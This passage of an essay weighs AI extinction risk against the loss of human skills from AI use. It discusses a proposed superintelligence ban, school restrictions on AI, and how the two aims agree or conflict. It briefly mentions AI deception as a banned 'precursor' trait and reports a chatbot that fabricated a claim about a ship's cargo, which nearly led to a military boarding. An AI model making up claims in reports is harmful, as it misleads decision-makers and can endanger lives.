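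Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because being wrong would mean eternal damnation. Taken literally, such reasoning would put any sufficiently terrible scenario ahead of every other concern, however unlikely the scenario was. They note that governments spend relatively little on protection against asteroids because a strike is so unlikely. Price agrees that tiny probabilities cause this problem, but replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. His reply has become stronger since he wrote it, because even cautious forecasters now take seriously the possibility of near-superintelligence before 2029.

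Price's principle can show that a risk deserves attention, but not how much money it deserves. It also applies to a permanent loss of human agency, which could be a disaster of similar size and which nobody can rule out.

Richards and colleagues claim that giving priority to extinction may weaken work on known harms, but not the reverse. This can't be right if attention is as limited as they say, since a regulator that spends all its time on fake videos has none left for AI laboratories. They argue more convincingly that some work on present harms also reduces later risk. For example, learning to detect manipulation by today's chatbots could help with somewhat more capable ones.

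Some politicians have asked for attention to shift to present harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human survival exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The Lords also said they couldn't rule out catastrophe. Nobody has measured how much preparation such advice has delayed.

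### Banning superintelligence

Someone whose greatest fear is extinction wants to stop companies from building a superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed this in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not become law by early December.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines a superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition sets a lower bar than Nick Bostrom's, so the bill would apply much earlier. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)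 adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing AI and get approval before releasing it to the public.

The bill would also ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this may outlaw AI already in use. One of the traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research.

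A ban meant to prevent an intelligence explosion has to apply before the explosion starts, so it may need to cover some existing systems. But developers who risk 20 years in prison need to know what the law forbids. The bill defines a precursor very vaguely, as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In November Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

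A national ban would also do little if another country went ahead. For this reason, according to Roll Call, some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but President Trump has described superintelligence as a race that the United States must win.

Even a ban that worked everywhere would do little to protect people's skills. Casar's narrower version would still let pupils use existing chatbots to avoid homework. The full bill might restrict some of the models behind those chatbots, but only because they showed a dangerous trait.

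### Making people do the thinking

Someone who worries most about lost skills would probably start with schools. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, Klein (2026) links the two districts' restrictions to rising concern about over-reliance on technology.

New York City has paused pupils' use of AI for one year through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The pause affects about 600,000 children, two thirds of the total, with exceptions for assistive technology used by pupils with disabilities or those learning English, according to Gould (2026) in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. Teachers may still plan lessons with approved tools. They may not use AI to mark work or counsel a pupil in crisis, according to Taitt in *No AI until high school*. In Los Angeles, software now blocks all generative AI tools on the laptops and tablets that the district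 gives to pupils, according to Dale (2026) in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

It makes sense to be cautious with young children, who are still learning to read and calculate, especially as most of the newer studies of AI and learning involve college students. But the restrictions largely miss AI use at home, where it may do the most harm. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that pupils can still use chatbots there on their own devices. Nobody at home can see whether they are doing the work themselves. In class a teacher can guide them, and teacher-guided lessons with AI raised maths scores in Sierra Leone. Schools could block useful AI and leave the harmful uses alone, unless they also move more writing and problem-solving into the classroom.

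The restrictions may not last, either. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy.

Developers could also change the software so that users have to think. A homework program could require a pupil to attempt the problem before it helped, and a diagnosis program could require a doctor to enter her own diagnosis before it showed its own. The evidence on such designs is mixed. In Turkey, pupils whose AI tutor gave hints avoided the harm seen with the ordinary chatbot, but they did no better than pupils who used a textbook.

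Demanding designs also have a commercial problem, because a pupil who finds one tiresome can switch to a chatbot that just gives the answer. A school or hospital can require such a design in the software it buys, but it can't control what people use in their own time.

### Where the aims agree and where they conflict

Independent testing could help with both dangers. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to American bills, describes a 2025 proposal for testing advanced AI. The proposal's definition of an adverse incident includes a loss of control over AI and a significant erosion of civil liberties, but it doesn't mention lost skill or judgement. Testers could check for those too, but they would need more time. A laboratory may be able to check within days whether a model will help design a virus. Researchers would have to follow doctors for months to find out whether a model makes them worse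 at diagnosis, and by then the company might have replaced the model.

Keeping human experts in practice would help too. A hospital could have its doctors read some scans without AI every week, and an AI company could have its engineers write and review some code unaided. Unaided work is slower, so a company that insists on it may lose business unless regulators require it of competitors as well.

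People on both sides can also support limits on what AI may decide. Richards and colleagues, who oppose making extinction a global priority, think nearly everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. An incident in spring 2026 shows why such limits matter even without a superintelligence. According to CNN, as cited in Jacobin, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot fabricated a claim that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials examined the report and called off the operation. A rule that humans must make the decision would not have helped if those officials had lacked the time or knowledge to question the report.

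In other cases, reducing one danger could increase the other. Richards and colleagues give the example of limiting open release, the practice of letting anyone download and adapt a model. Such limits might keep a dangerous system from spreading beyond human control, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. Everyone might then depend on the same few systems, whereas research by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues suggests people learn more reliably from many specialised ones.

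Making AI safer could also make people less skilled, because they have less reason to check a system they can trust. Progress against misalignment therefore won't automatically protect people's skills, though this is no reason to keep AI untrustworthy.

The conflict is most direct for safety researchers, who have the strongest reason to hand work to AI just when they most need their own judgement. They could protect that judgement by working without AI one day a week, but their research would probably go more slowly. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how soon superintelligence arrives and how quickly skills fade, and both are uncertain.

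### Both at once, or one after the other?

Most attempts to reconcile the two sides start from links between the dangers. Price wants people to work on both together, because the same institutions will have to regulate both and decisions about today's AI may limit what people can do later. He also thinks this would reduce inefficient specialisation. He credits similar points to a 2023 paper by Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher on short- and long-term AI risks.

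*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and advises people to assume that claims that one worry distracts from another are generally false. It relies on Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which covered only public opinion and so can't support such a broad rule. Gilardi himself drew a more modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or" and that people need to understand both immediate and future challenges.

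*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how AI could affect humanity's chances of survival without becoming superintelligent, by making existing threats worse or helping people deal with them. The incident with the Chinese ship fits this idea, since over-reliance on an ordinary chatbot could have contributed to a war between nuclear powers. Training analysts to check such reports would be work on both present harm and existential risk.

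These links don't show how a government should divide a fixed budget. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends devoting most time and energy to urgent risks now, and says protection against existential risks will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence. It accepts that a superintelligence could be extremely dangerous. It also supports research on misalignment in current systems, partly because this might provide clues about misalignment in more capable ones.

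That order works only if there is time to do one job and then the other. In July 2025 Brookings thought there was plenty of time, because it saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later OpenAI announced an automated research intern. The announcement removes one of the article's main reasons for waiting, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

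Governments also can't solve cognitive harm first and then move on to extinction, because schools will have to decide how pupils use AI for as long as AI exists. It would be more practical to divide the work between institutions, with schools and hospitals studying what happens to people's skills while AI specialists test the most capable models. The two efforts would still compete for some research money and for the few people who understand both AI and how people learn.
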